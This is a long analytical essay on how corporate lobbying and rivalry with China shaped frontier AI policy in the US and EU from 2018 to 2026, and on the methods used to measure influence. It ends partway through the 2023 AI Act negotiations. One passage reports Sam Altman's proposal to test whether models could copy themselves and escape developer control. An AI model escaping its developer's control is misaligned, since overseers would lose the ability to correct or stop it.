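# Corporate lobbying, rivalry with China and the making of frontier AI policy

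## Who works on frontier AI policy, and how influence on it can be shown

Frontier AI policy consists of the laws, agency rules, export restrictions and voluntary agreements that bear on the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that train them. Most of it is recent. The European Union, California and New York began writing rules for such models in the 2020s with few precedents to copy, and the companies held much of the technical knowledge that the drafters needed.

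Companies lobby over frontier AI rules that would bind them, and many American officials and politicians hold that the United States must develop AI faster than China. When a bill fails, people who want stricter rules often blame lobbying or the rivalry with China. They may be right, but a bill can fail for several reasons at once.

### The actors

Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They do not all want the same thing from government. In *Capitol Hill Climbing*, the blogger cainhillier (2026) names OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among the donors to Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, and Anthropic among the donors to Public First Action, which supports it. A company that supports regulation may also benefit from it, since a developer with a large compliance staff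 can absorb duties that would hurt a smaller rival, though people at the company may also believe what they say about the risks.

Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors that developers use to train their models. They care most about export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in younger companies and mostly want light rules. Trade associations speak for many firms, which helps companies that don't want to put their own names to unpopular positions.

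Governance organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, are the think tanks, research institutes and campaign groups that work on rules for frontier AI but don't build it. They too have funders and aims, and a claim that they influenced a law needs the same proof as a claim that Nvidia did.

Security officials also work on AI policy, in the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. Many of them, and many members of Congress, are China hawks, who think rivalry with China should govern AI policy, whether through faster development at home, denying China technology, or both. A common form of this view is the race argument, that regulating American developers would let China take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks the regulation would reduce. Proponents of the strongest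 version accept that the risks are real, but say that slowing down the United States would not prevent dangerous systems from appearing and would only mean that a government with less regard for anyone else's safety or freedom had them first.

Legislatures and agencies make the decisions. In the United States, Congress can pass federal laws and override state laws, which is called preemption. State legislatures can act on their own until Congress preempts them. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the Parliament and the member governments in the Council amend and adopt them. The Commission's AI Office supervises the rules for general-purpose models.

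### Means of influence, and what the public can see of them

Lobbying is a direct attempt by a company's own staff or a hired firm to persuade officials or legislators. Most of it consists of providing information. In cainhillier's account, lobbyists brief congressional staff, suggest changes to technical definitions, draft bill text, and tell their clients which members may be friendly. Gifts play little part, because a 2007 statute and the ethics rules of both chambers effectively ban them.

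Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms above a small spending threshold file quarterly reports. Each report lists the total spent, the bills and issues lobbied on, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names, along with any senior government posts they held in the past twenty years. It does not name the officials they met or break down spending by issue. It can show that a company lobbied on an AI bill, but not whether the company supported or opposed it. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying need not register.

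The European Parliament, Council and Commission jointly run the EU's Transparency Register, which lists each registered organisation's estimated yearly lobbying spending and the legislative files it follows. Registration is voluntary, but commissioners and their senior staff may meet only registered lobbyists, and they publish those meetings. Members of the Parliament must also publish theirs. These records give researchers dates and names that the American filings lack. Records are weaker for the Council because each national government follows its own rules on lobbying at home.

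Public comments and testimony leave the fullest record. To issue a binding rule, a US agency must usually publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones in the final rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the exceptions to this duty as narrow. Most agencies post the comments online. Conversations before the proposal is published leave much less of a record.

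In the United States, an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, may take up to $5,000 a year from one person and give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Two court decisions in 2010, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org*, allowed super PACs to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from companies, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not have to. These nonprofits may pass money on to a super PAC, whose filings then list only the nonprofit's name. Europe has no close counterpart to this system. National laws there govern campaign money, and several ban company donations.

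Companies also pay for research, conferences and advertising, which can shape which problems and remedies people discuss before anyone drafts a rule. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, and disclosure law covers very little of it. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about AI companies in 2024, the experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence.

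### From Stigler's theory of capture to a stricter definition

The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of regulatory capture in 1971, writing that, in general, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for ..." (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Mancur Olson had already described a mechanism in 1965. A few firms each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, while each member of the public stands to lose very little, so only the firms organise.

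Dickinson uses this to argue for light regulation of AI. He argues that if the largest technology companies are likely to shape any rules written for them, those rules will tend to protect them from newcomers, and that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules well. He wants courts to apply the general law of fraud, contract and negligence instead. His argument is hard to dismiss because it does not depend on AI being harmless. But most governance organisations worry about a different danger, that companies will weaken the rules or stop them. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to specify whether companies gained rules that protect them from newcomers, or weakened or stopped rules that would have constrained them.

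Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, thought scholars had been alleging regulatory capture far too freely. In their definition, which Philip Wallach quotes in a review of their book, capture means that regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, through the intent and action of the industry. One favourable decision does not meet this definition, and neither does a rule that suits the industry but came about for other reasons.

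The public interest is the hardest part to define. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, and treating capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. For frontier AI there is often no such statute, because many of the contests were over whether to pass one at all.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, find some famous evidence of capture thin. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would grow more inclined over time to take the railroads' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have long cited it as proof that capture occurred. A century later the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped seeking changes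 to a cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and presumed that they liked the barrier it raised against new competitors. Carpenter and Moss point out that the rule could also have lasted through inertia, because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public supported it.

Carpenter's own chapter in the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, extends the complaint to statistical work, where generations of researchers have found correlations between regulatory decisions and what an industry wanted. One would expect a rule to match an industry's wishes under capture, but also if the industry had the better argument or officials already wanted the same thing.

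### Four tests of influence

Influence is broader than capture and can be harmless, as when a lobbyist points out a drafting error in a bill. A company has influenced a rule if the rule would have been different without the company's efforts. Nobody can observe what the rule would have been, so researchers rely on indirect evidence.

The quickest method is preference attainment, in which a researcher records what each group asked for and scores how close the outcome came to it. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on US agencies, uses this method. It groups the organisations that lobbied on a rule into coalitions and, for a random sample of rules, codes by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it sought. The method allows comparison across many cases, but it does not separate influence from luck, and groups can distort the score by asking for more than they expect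 to get.

Process tracing examines a single case in more depth. The researcher collects drafts, letters, calendars and interviews to work out what changed, when, and at whose request. If a change came before a meeting, the meeting did not cause it. But the method depends on surviving documents, and the most important ones may never become public.

Another approach is to compare draft texts, to see whether an amendment adopts a lobbyist's wording or drops a clause the lobbyist attacked. Shared wording is strong evidence of contact, unless both sides copied it from an older law. A dropped clause is much weaker evidence, because clauses are often dropped. An analysis of hundreds of US rules from 2016 to 2026, published on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, found that only about a third of proposed obligations survived unchanged into the final rule and most disappeared entirely. In *Who Gets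 Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) also checked a program that compares texts against human readers, and found that it could not reliably distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance.

The last test is to find cases where the pressures push in opposite directions. If developers and China hawks both oppose a safety bill and it fails, the outcome doesn't show which group mattered. Chip exports are more informative, because Nvidia wanted to sell to China and many hawks wanted to stop it. Such cases are rare, and a group that wins on chips may not win on safety rules, where officials weigh different considerations.

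### An invented example

Suppose a state senator introduces a frontier AI bill whose main provisions would require developers to pay for a yearly outside audit, create a state office of twenty people to read the audits, and fine companies that break the rules. A trade association asks the committee to drop all three and accept a safety report that each company writes about itself. Its lobbyists hold eleven meetings in six weeks. The bill then leaves committee with the fines intact, the office removed, and the audit replaced by the company report.

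The association got two of its three requests, as measured by preference attainment, and a newspaper could fairly report that the committee weakened the bill after heavy lobbying. But the lobbying may not have caused the change, because there are at least four other possible explanations.

- The budget. The legislature's fiscal staff price the new office at $6 million in a deficit year. That would explain the loss of the office. It would not explain the loss of the audit, which the companies were going to pay for.
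- Legal doubt. The committee's lawyers warn that a court may strike down the audit because it conflicts with federal law.
- The legislator's own view. The committee chair voted against compulsory audits in another industry years ago. She would also be the first to accept a meeting with the association, so meetings and outcome would go together even if the meetings changed nothing.
- Public opinion. A poll finds that voters in the chair's district worry more about jobs than about AI accidents.

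With some documents added to the example, the fiscal estimate turns out to predate the first meeting, so the change to the office can be explained without lobbying. On 3 March the lawyers advise limiting the audit to the largest developers. On 10 March the association writes to ask that a company report replace the audit entirely, and on 20 March the committee adopts an amendment that copies the letter's definition of that report word for word. Lobbying therefore probably explains the step from a smaller audit to no audit. That is a much smaller effect than the newspaper's story implies, but it is a real effect on the most important part of the bill.

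A historian of an actual bill seldom has a file this good. More often the score is public and the lawyers' memo is not.

### What studies outside AI have found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the largest study of lobbying in Washington, gives little support to the idea that money simply buys policy. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active, interviewed people on every side, and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change on about six in ten issues, and the better-funded side won only slightly more often than chance would suggest. One reason was that rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier victories, so the advantage of wealthy groups may lie in policies that nobody manages to change.

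In 2018 there was hardly any law on advanced AI models, so a company that wanted no new law wanted policy to stay the same, which is the most common outcome in Washington. Measured by preference attainment, that company would count as a winner most of the time, even if it had not lobbied.

Work on agency rules finds a clearer business advantage, though the results conflict. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of the field that early studies found little sign that business comments carried special weight. But in 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with the almost 1,700 comments submitted on them, and found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules while other commenters did not. The influence grew as the share of business commenters rose. The study is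 careful, but it covers only a few dozen rules and cannot fully rule out that businesses raised points the agencies would have accepted from anyone.

More recent work examines what agencies do with the comments they receive. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, separating the binding text from the explanatory preamble, where agencies discuss the comments. For about two-thirds of the citations to comments, the agency made no responsive change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies expect lawsuits and cite their most likely critics to show a court that they listened. A company cited often in a preamble may therefore have failed to change the rule.

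Comments can have somewhat more influence on rules with a large economic impact, though mostly on small points. *When Will They Listen?*, a paper on such rules, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded much less often.

Fan and Yao studied a smaller unit than the earlier studies, the single obligation, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. They matched some 70,000 comments to obligations in rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency from 2010 to 2022. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the rest, but within a single rule the link was weaker and could have been chance. Most of the revisions fell on obligations that no commenter had mentioned, so something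 other than comments was driving most of the changes. The agency also revised obligations that drew opposition about as often as those that drew support. The sample leans toward rules that attracted unusual attention, and a study of comments cannot detect a company that shaped the proposal before it was published, because that company would have had nothing left to ask for.

How far this applies to frontier AI is uncertain. These studies rely on comparing a proposed rule with the final one. Tran and colleagues, who collected comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI, could not test influence because many of the proceedings had not led to a regulation. Much frontier AI policy has come through state bills, executive orders and private negotiation, where nobody has to publish requests for changes or respond to them.

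## 2018 to 2023: competition with China enters AI policy, and companies ask for regulation

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military priorities. The bill also carries many unrelated provisions, because Congress has passed one every year for six decades. Congress told the commission to study American competitiveness, technological advantage over rivals, research, the workforce, and the risks and ethics of military AI.

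Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners, a mix of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chairman. Senior executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft also sat on the commission.

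The commissioners finished in March 2021. Schmidt, Work and colleagues warned two House subcommittees in their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) that on current trends China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the Pentagon ready to use AI throughout its work by 2025, and non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also asked for a technology council led by the vice president, a civilian academy to train government technologists, easier immigration for AI experts, and a chip industry at least two generations ahead of China's.

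On safety, the commissioners proposed better testing of the government's own AI systems, a public commitment that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and talks with competitors about how AI might destabilise a crisis. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Apart from export controls and foreign investment screening, they proposed little that would have bound private developers. The privacy group EPIC complained that the final report gave Congress no substantive limits on AI use to enact. But Congress was not close to passing a law on advanced models in 2021, so the commissioners had little regulation to argue against. They used the rivalry with China mainly to argue for public spending.

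### Schmidt's investments

Several commissioners had a commercial interest in the advice they gave. Simonite (2021) pointed out in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* that their companies were competing for Pentagon contracts, including a $10 billion cloud computing project. Schmidt had invested in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sells AI to the military. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he was chairman (reposted by Common Dreams, 2024). Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, told CNBC that this was "absolutely a conflict of interest". CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule, and noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside group of industry participants.

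*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt had given the government a 38-page disclosure of his financial conflicts, but that officials withheld all of it from the public. Winters was a lawyer at EPIC, which had sued the commission for access to its meetings and records. The commissioners list transparency as one of their two guiding principles, and they streamed five public sessions and released more than 2,500 pages under freedom of information law. But Winters writes that the commission at first refused to comply with the open-government laws, and that a court ordered it to open its meetings and records.

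Schmidt also had financial ties to China. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that he had pursued business and personal connections with the Chinese AI industry while warning officials about it. Quartz reported that in 2019 his private foundation put $17 million into a fund that channels money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with AI companies in its portfolio. These ties raise ethical questions, but they also make it harder to attribute his warnings to his investments, since some of the restrictions he recommended could have cost him money.

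The other commissioners signed the report too, and many of them had no start-ups to promote. Someone with nothing to gain could have made the same recommendations if they believed that China was catching up. Schmidt's conflict of interest is a good reason to check the commission's claims, but it doesn't show that his investments changed its advice.

### What Congress adopted

The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence bill for fiscal year 2021, ExecutiveGov (2021) reported. Its former spokesperson told The Batch, a newsletter on AI, that the figure was 19 (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021). These recommendations included money for civilian AI research and a test of military recruits' computational thinking. The newsletter also stated that over 190 laws in 2021 contained the commission's recommendations, which is almost certainly a mistake. The commission had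 claimed only to have inspired hundreds of bills, some of which were already law.

More measures followed in the bill for 2022, which authorised new investment in AI, created career paths for digital specialists and set up a trial of faster purchasing, according to CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a set of comments by analysts at the Center for a New American Security. The analysts regretted that Congress had left out stronger recruitment measures, more money for research infrastructure and the digital academy. They were sympathetic commentators, and Work was a senior fellow at their think tank, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted. Congress also asked for reports on what was being done about the commission's defence recommendations, in a section of the bill catalogued in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*.

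Measured by preference attainment, the commission did very well. One of its successes is documented well enough to trace. In March 2020 the commissioners recommended a task force and a pilot programme for a national AI research resource, which would give academics computing power that only large companies could afford. The recommendation is preserved in StratML, an archive of government plans. The law that Congress enacted the following winter ordered the National Science Foundation to set up such a task force, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported. This sequence is consistent with the commission having influenced the law. But the *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), claims a leading role for the institute in shaping the same provision. Both may deserve credit,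 and the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

Comparing the texts would not help much either. Congress had asked the commissioners for advice, and they supplied draft legislation in response, so shared wording would show that they did their job. The Senate Armed Services Committee, whose *FY22 NDAA Executive Summary* lists the commission's recommendations among the things it implemented, had helped create the commission. Many of the legislators who adopted the advice had already wanted advice of that kind.

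The commission also had influence beyond the defence bills. According to a summary of its final recommendations by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it urged the government to align export controls with the Netherlands and Japan and to keep high-end chips from abusive users. The Commerce Department introduced broad chip controls a year and a half later, in October 2022. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt, Work and the commission's executive director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from Schmidt's family fund. Winters notes that the group soon published a post describing protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". By 2022, some of the people who had used competition with China to argue for spending were also arguing against regulation.

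### A warning about the race itself

In February 2018, before the commission existed, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race carries risks of its own, separate from those of an actual race. They accepted that the description had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world. In an actual race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and states are more likely to come into conflict. Talk of a race adds to the danger because officials who become convinced that one is on may act accordingly, and their rivals will respond in kind.

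The same worry soon appeared inside the security establishment. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called the idea of an AI arms race a mistaken view of the risks. It warned that the greater danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

These arguments were about what could happen, and there was little evidence yet that it had. A defender of the commission could reply that the race would exist whatever anyone called it, and that a government that refused to mention it would prepare badly. The commission's record partly supports each side. Its members took testing and crisis stability seriously while using the language of a race throughout. But they treated safety as a way to help the United States win, because soldiers and voters would not accept systems they couldn't trust. They did not consider going slower, and it is hard to see how they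 could have when the aim was to win a race.

### Licensing, voluntary commitments and an executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Congress was holding hearings on general-purpose AI. On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

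Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, also wanted a new agency, with safety reviews before release like those for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead asked for "precision regulation", her company's term for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. IBM sold AI to other businesses and was not competing to build the largest models, so the two companies' positions matched their commercial interests fairly well.

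Stigler's theory of capture predicts that established companies would want licensing, because it lets the government keep newcomers out. Altman said that new laws should not stop smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers working at a smaller scale. Such an exemption would have protected most start-ups, but not one trying to catch up with OpenAI. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing for advanced models, and Microsoft's president spoke in favour of it. Congress did not enact the framework.

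The White House moved faster and, on 21 July 2023, announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Other promises covered labelling AI-generated content and reporting publicly what models could and could not do. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

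The commitments contained no deadlines or penalties, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that breaks a public promise to its customers. Several signatories already did much of what they promised. The White House and the companies negotiated the text in private and published no drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which side asked for which promise or whether the companies removed any stronger ones.

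Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, created the first binding duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order did not require a licence or give officials any new power to stop a release.

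The main threshold was about five times the computing power that outside researchers estimated for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so it probably covered no existing model. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023, had already given the same number as an example of a possible threshold. Its many authors included staff of governance organisations, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The drafters of the order may have taken the number from the paper, but 10^26 is also the next power of ten above the computing power used for the largest models of 2023, so the two groups could easily have chosen it independently.

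The order also directed NIST, the federal standards agency, to produce guidelines on generative AI and provide places where developers could test their systems. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

If the companies made voluntary promises in July to head off binding rules, that plan failed within about three months, at least with the White House. But the order mostly required companies to report on work that the leading ones had already promised to do. It could have satisfied both a company that wanted light regulation and an official who wanted information quickly and had no new law to rely on.

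### What senators and witnesses said about China

The May hearing was the first of six on oversight of AI that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that industry representatives expressed and senators then took up. She found three: that AI is enormously beneficial, that it is impossible to stop, and that American AI companies carry national values. She calls the third belief "AI nationalism".

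Her examples of the last theme include Rijul Gupta, head of a deepfake detection company, who warned senators not to adopt China's state-driven approach to regulation. William Dally of Nvidia asked them to balance national security and the risk of abuse against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open societies. Leach argues that language like this makes criticism of the companies sound un-American. She also points to a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might hold it back.

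Leach shows that companies and senators talked about China in similar ways, but she is less convincing on who influenced whom. She writes that senators took up the connection between AI development and American values after industry representatives made it. But Coons made his remark at the first hearing, in May 2023, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. (Leach attributes Dally's remark to the first hearing, but her list of witnesses places him at the third.) Coons may have heard the argument from companies in private or from Schmidt's commission, which had been making it to Congress since 2019, or he may have reached it by himself.

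Her description of the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry is also too strong. In one passage she counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, of whom she classes eight simply as industry and five as partly or formerly connected to it. The five include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing for insiders. Such witnesses were unlikely to be speaking for the companies. Leach also gives representative quotations without saying how often each theme appeared, so a reader cannot tell whether AI nationalism dominated the hearings or came up a few times in 15 hours.

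The hearings led to no general law on frontier AI. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours strict rules, wrote in *Generative Influence* (2026) that Congress had still failed to regulate AI meaningfully by early 2026. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but procedure matters too. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has happened inside the annual defence bill. Proposals about military readiness or China fit naturally into that bill, which Congress passes every year. A proposal for an agency to license software companies would normally have to pass on its own, and most standalone bills fail. The commission's recommendations therefore had an advantage over Altman's proposal, regardless of how many lobbyists supported either.

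### What experts say about the companies' methods

Much of what companies do to influence policy happens outside hearings. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry tries to influence regulation in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, and advocacy, which includes lobbying, in 13. Ten experts mentioned academic capture, where dependence on company money or access shapes what researchers study and conclude. Nine mentioned information management, or control over what policymakers learn. Seven mentioned companies' influence through prestige, and seven their influence on the media. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

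Interviews are a good way to discover methods that leave no public record. A former official can describe how a company's briefing changed a committee's questions, which no lobbying report would show. Researchers can also use interviews to find documents or meetings to investigate.

But the counts show only how many experts raised a topic. A channel that 15 experts named could matter less than one that seven named, if the second is harder to see or has more effect when it works. The 17 experts, who study or work on AI policy, were also answering questions about capture, and they may have read the same articles and repeated each other's impressions. Their answers can't establish whether a particular rule would have been different without the companies. Wei and colleagues asked whether and how companies pursue capture, and interviews are better suited to that than to measuring how often companies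 succeed.

### Why companies asked for rules

One explanation for Altman's testimony is that he meant it. OpenAI had already warned about a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions in its charter, published in 2018 before the company sold any products. People at several frontier developers had worried about dangerous AI for years before there was any regulation to influence. A developer who believes AI is dangerous also has a reason to want rules for everyone, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

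Another explanation is that asking for regulation was good strategy. It made the companies look responsible and gave their executives a part in officials' discussions of the rules. It also carried little risk, since Congress seldom passes legislation. Meanwhile, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels for lighter duties under the EU's AI Act. Some critics thought the warnings about AI also served the companies. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial reposted by the AI Now Institute, argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to compete, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

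The editorial's argument has a weakness, because a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone risks the public believing it and demanding a ban. But an executive may sincerely fear what AI could do and still prefer the version of regulation that costs his company least.

What companies did later is better evidence of their sincerity than what they said in 2023. If they sincerely wanted regulation, they would likely support particular bills with real penalties, especially bills that had a chance of passing and would burden them more than their rivals. Companies that mainly wanted to shape or prevent regulation would likely praise rules in general but oppose each specific bill, and ask for a federal law chiefly to cancel state laws.

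Some of the later conduct fits the strategic reading. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman helped fund, had raised $125 million by June 2026, according to Cooper (2026), a columnist at *The American Prospect*. Its offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A preference for federal rules isn't suspicious in itself, because Altman's proposed licensing agency would have been federal too. It would be suspicious if the federal law these groups want only removed the duties that states have placed on frontier developers, without creating enforceable federal ones.

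Anthropic's conduct fits better with the view that it sincerely wants regulation. Public First Action, which Anthropic helped to fund, says it has raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). But Anthropic might also gain from strict rules, so supporting a rule that hurt its own business most would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

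Even this kind of evidence has limits. Brockman's donation was his own, not OpenAI's, and he made it after Washington had become much more hostile to regulation. Altman could have wanted a licensing agency in May 2023 and changed his mind by 2025.

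## The European Union, 2023 to 2026: rules for general-purpose models and their revision

The European Union was writing its AI Act while Congress was holding hearings. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The successive drafts are public, and journalists have obtained some of the companies' letters and meeting records through freedom of information requests, so readers can compare what a company asked for with what lawmakers changed.

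### What businesses and other groups wanted

Before drafting the Act, the Commission held a public consultation from February to June 2020. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, excluding those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who had not identified themselves. Companies and business associations submitted about 40 percent of the analysed responses. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much various risks of AI concerned them, and how important they considered mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

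Businesses rated the mandatory requirements 4.18 on average, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. They were less concerned about the risks, at 3.92 compared with 4.60 for non-governmental organisations. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

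The scores suggest that businesses wanted rules, though weaker ones than other groups did. But a company can tell the Commission that accuracy is important without committing to any particular rule, and in their written comments business groups tended to ask for fewer mandatory requirements and more self-regulation. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and the scores don't cover what became the main dispute, which was whether duties should fall on the developer of a general-purpose model or on the company that uses it for a particular purpose.

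### The drafts up to June 2023, and OpenAI's white paper

The Commission's 2021 text regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but it set none for general-purpose models as such. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to meet the duties itself.

This suited the large developers. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, reports that Microsoft and Google had both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use. But by 2022, member governments and members of the Parliament wanted to extend the Act to general-purpose systems.

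OpenAI tried to limit the extension. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper, which TIME later obtained and published. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself. It asked lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check. Finally, it asked to be allowed to update a system for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment.

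The Council's initial position, adopted by the member governments in December 2022, would have applied the high-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them, to any general-purpose system that could serve a high-risk purpose.

Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 came closer to OpenAI's view. It left out the amendment on content that could pass for human work and gave "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data, their own shorter list of duties. Their developers would have had to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported the new category. Lawmakers also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, a change that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

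Measured by preference attainment, OpenAI did well, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights concluded that "they got what they asked for". But the documents don't show that the white paper caused the changes. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, while the text that matched its wishes was Parliament's, and the released records do not connect the two. ChatGPT had also appeared in between, which gave members a reason to write duties specifically for models of that kind. And Microsoft and Google had been making a similar argument, so even if lobbying did change the text, OpenAI's share of the credit is unclear. (Perrigo describes the June text as final, but it was Parliament's position for the negotiations that followed.)

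In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to require licences only for AI models above a certain capability level. Critics have often cited the white paper as proof that he did not mean it, but the white paper was about GPT-3, so the two positions are compatible in principle. His other remarks that month are harder to reconcile with support for regulation. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, and then said that it had no plans to leave.

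### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

After June 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated a joint text. They made early progress on a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this approach.

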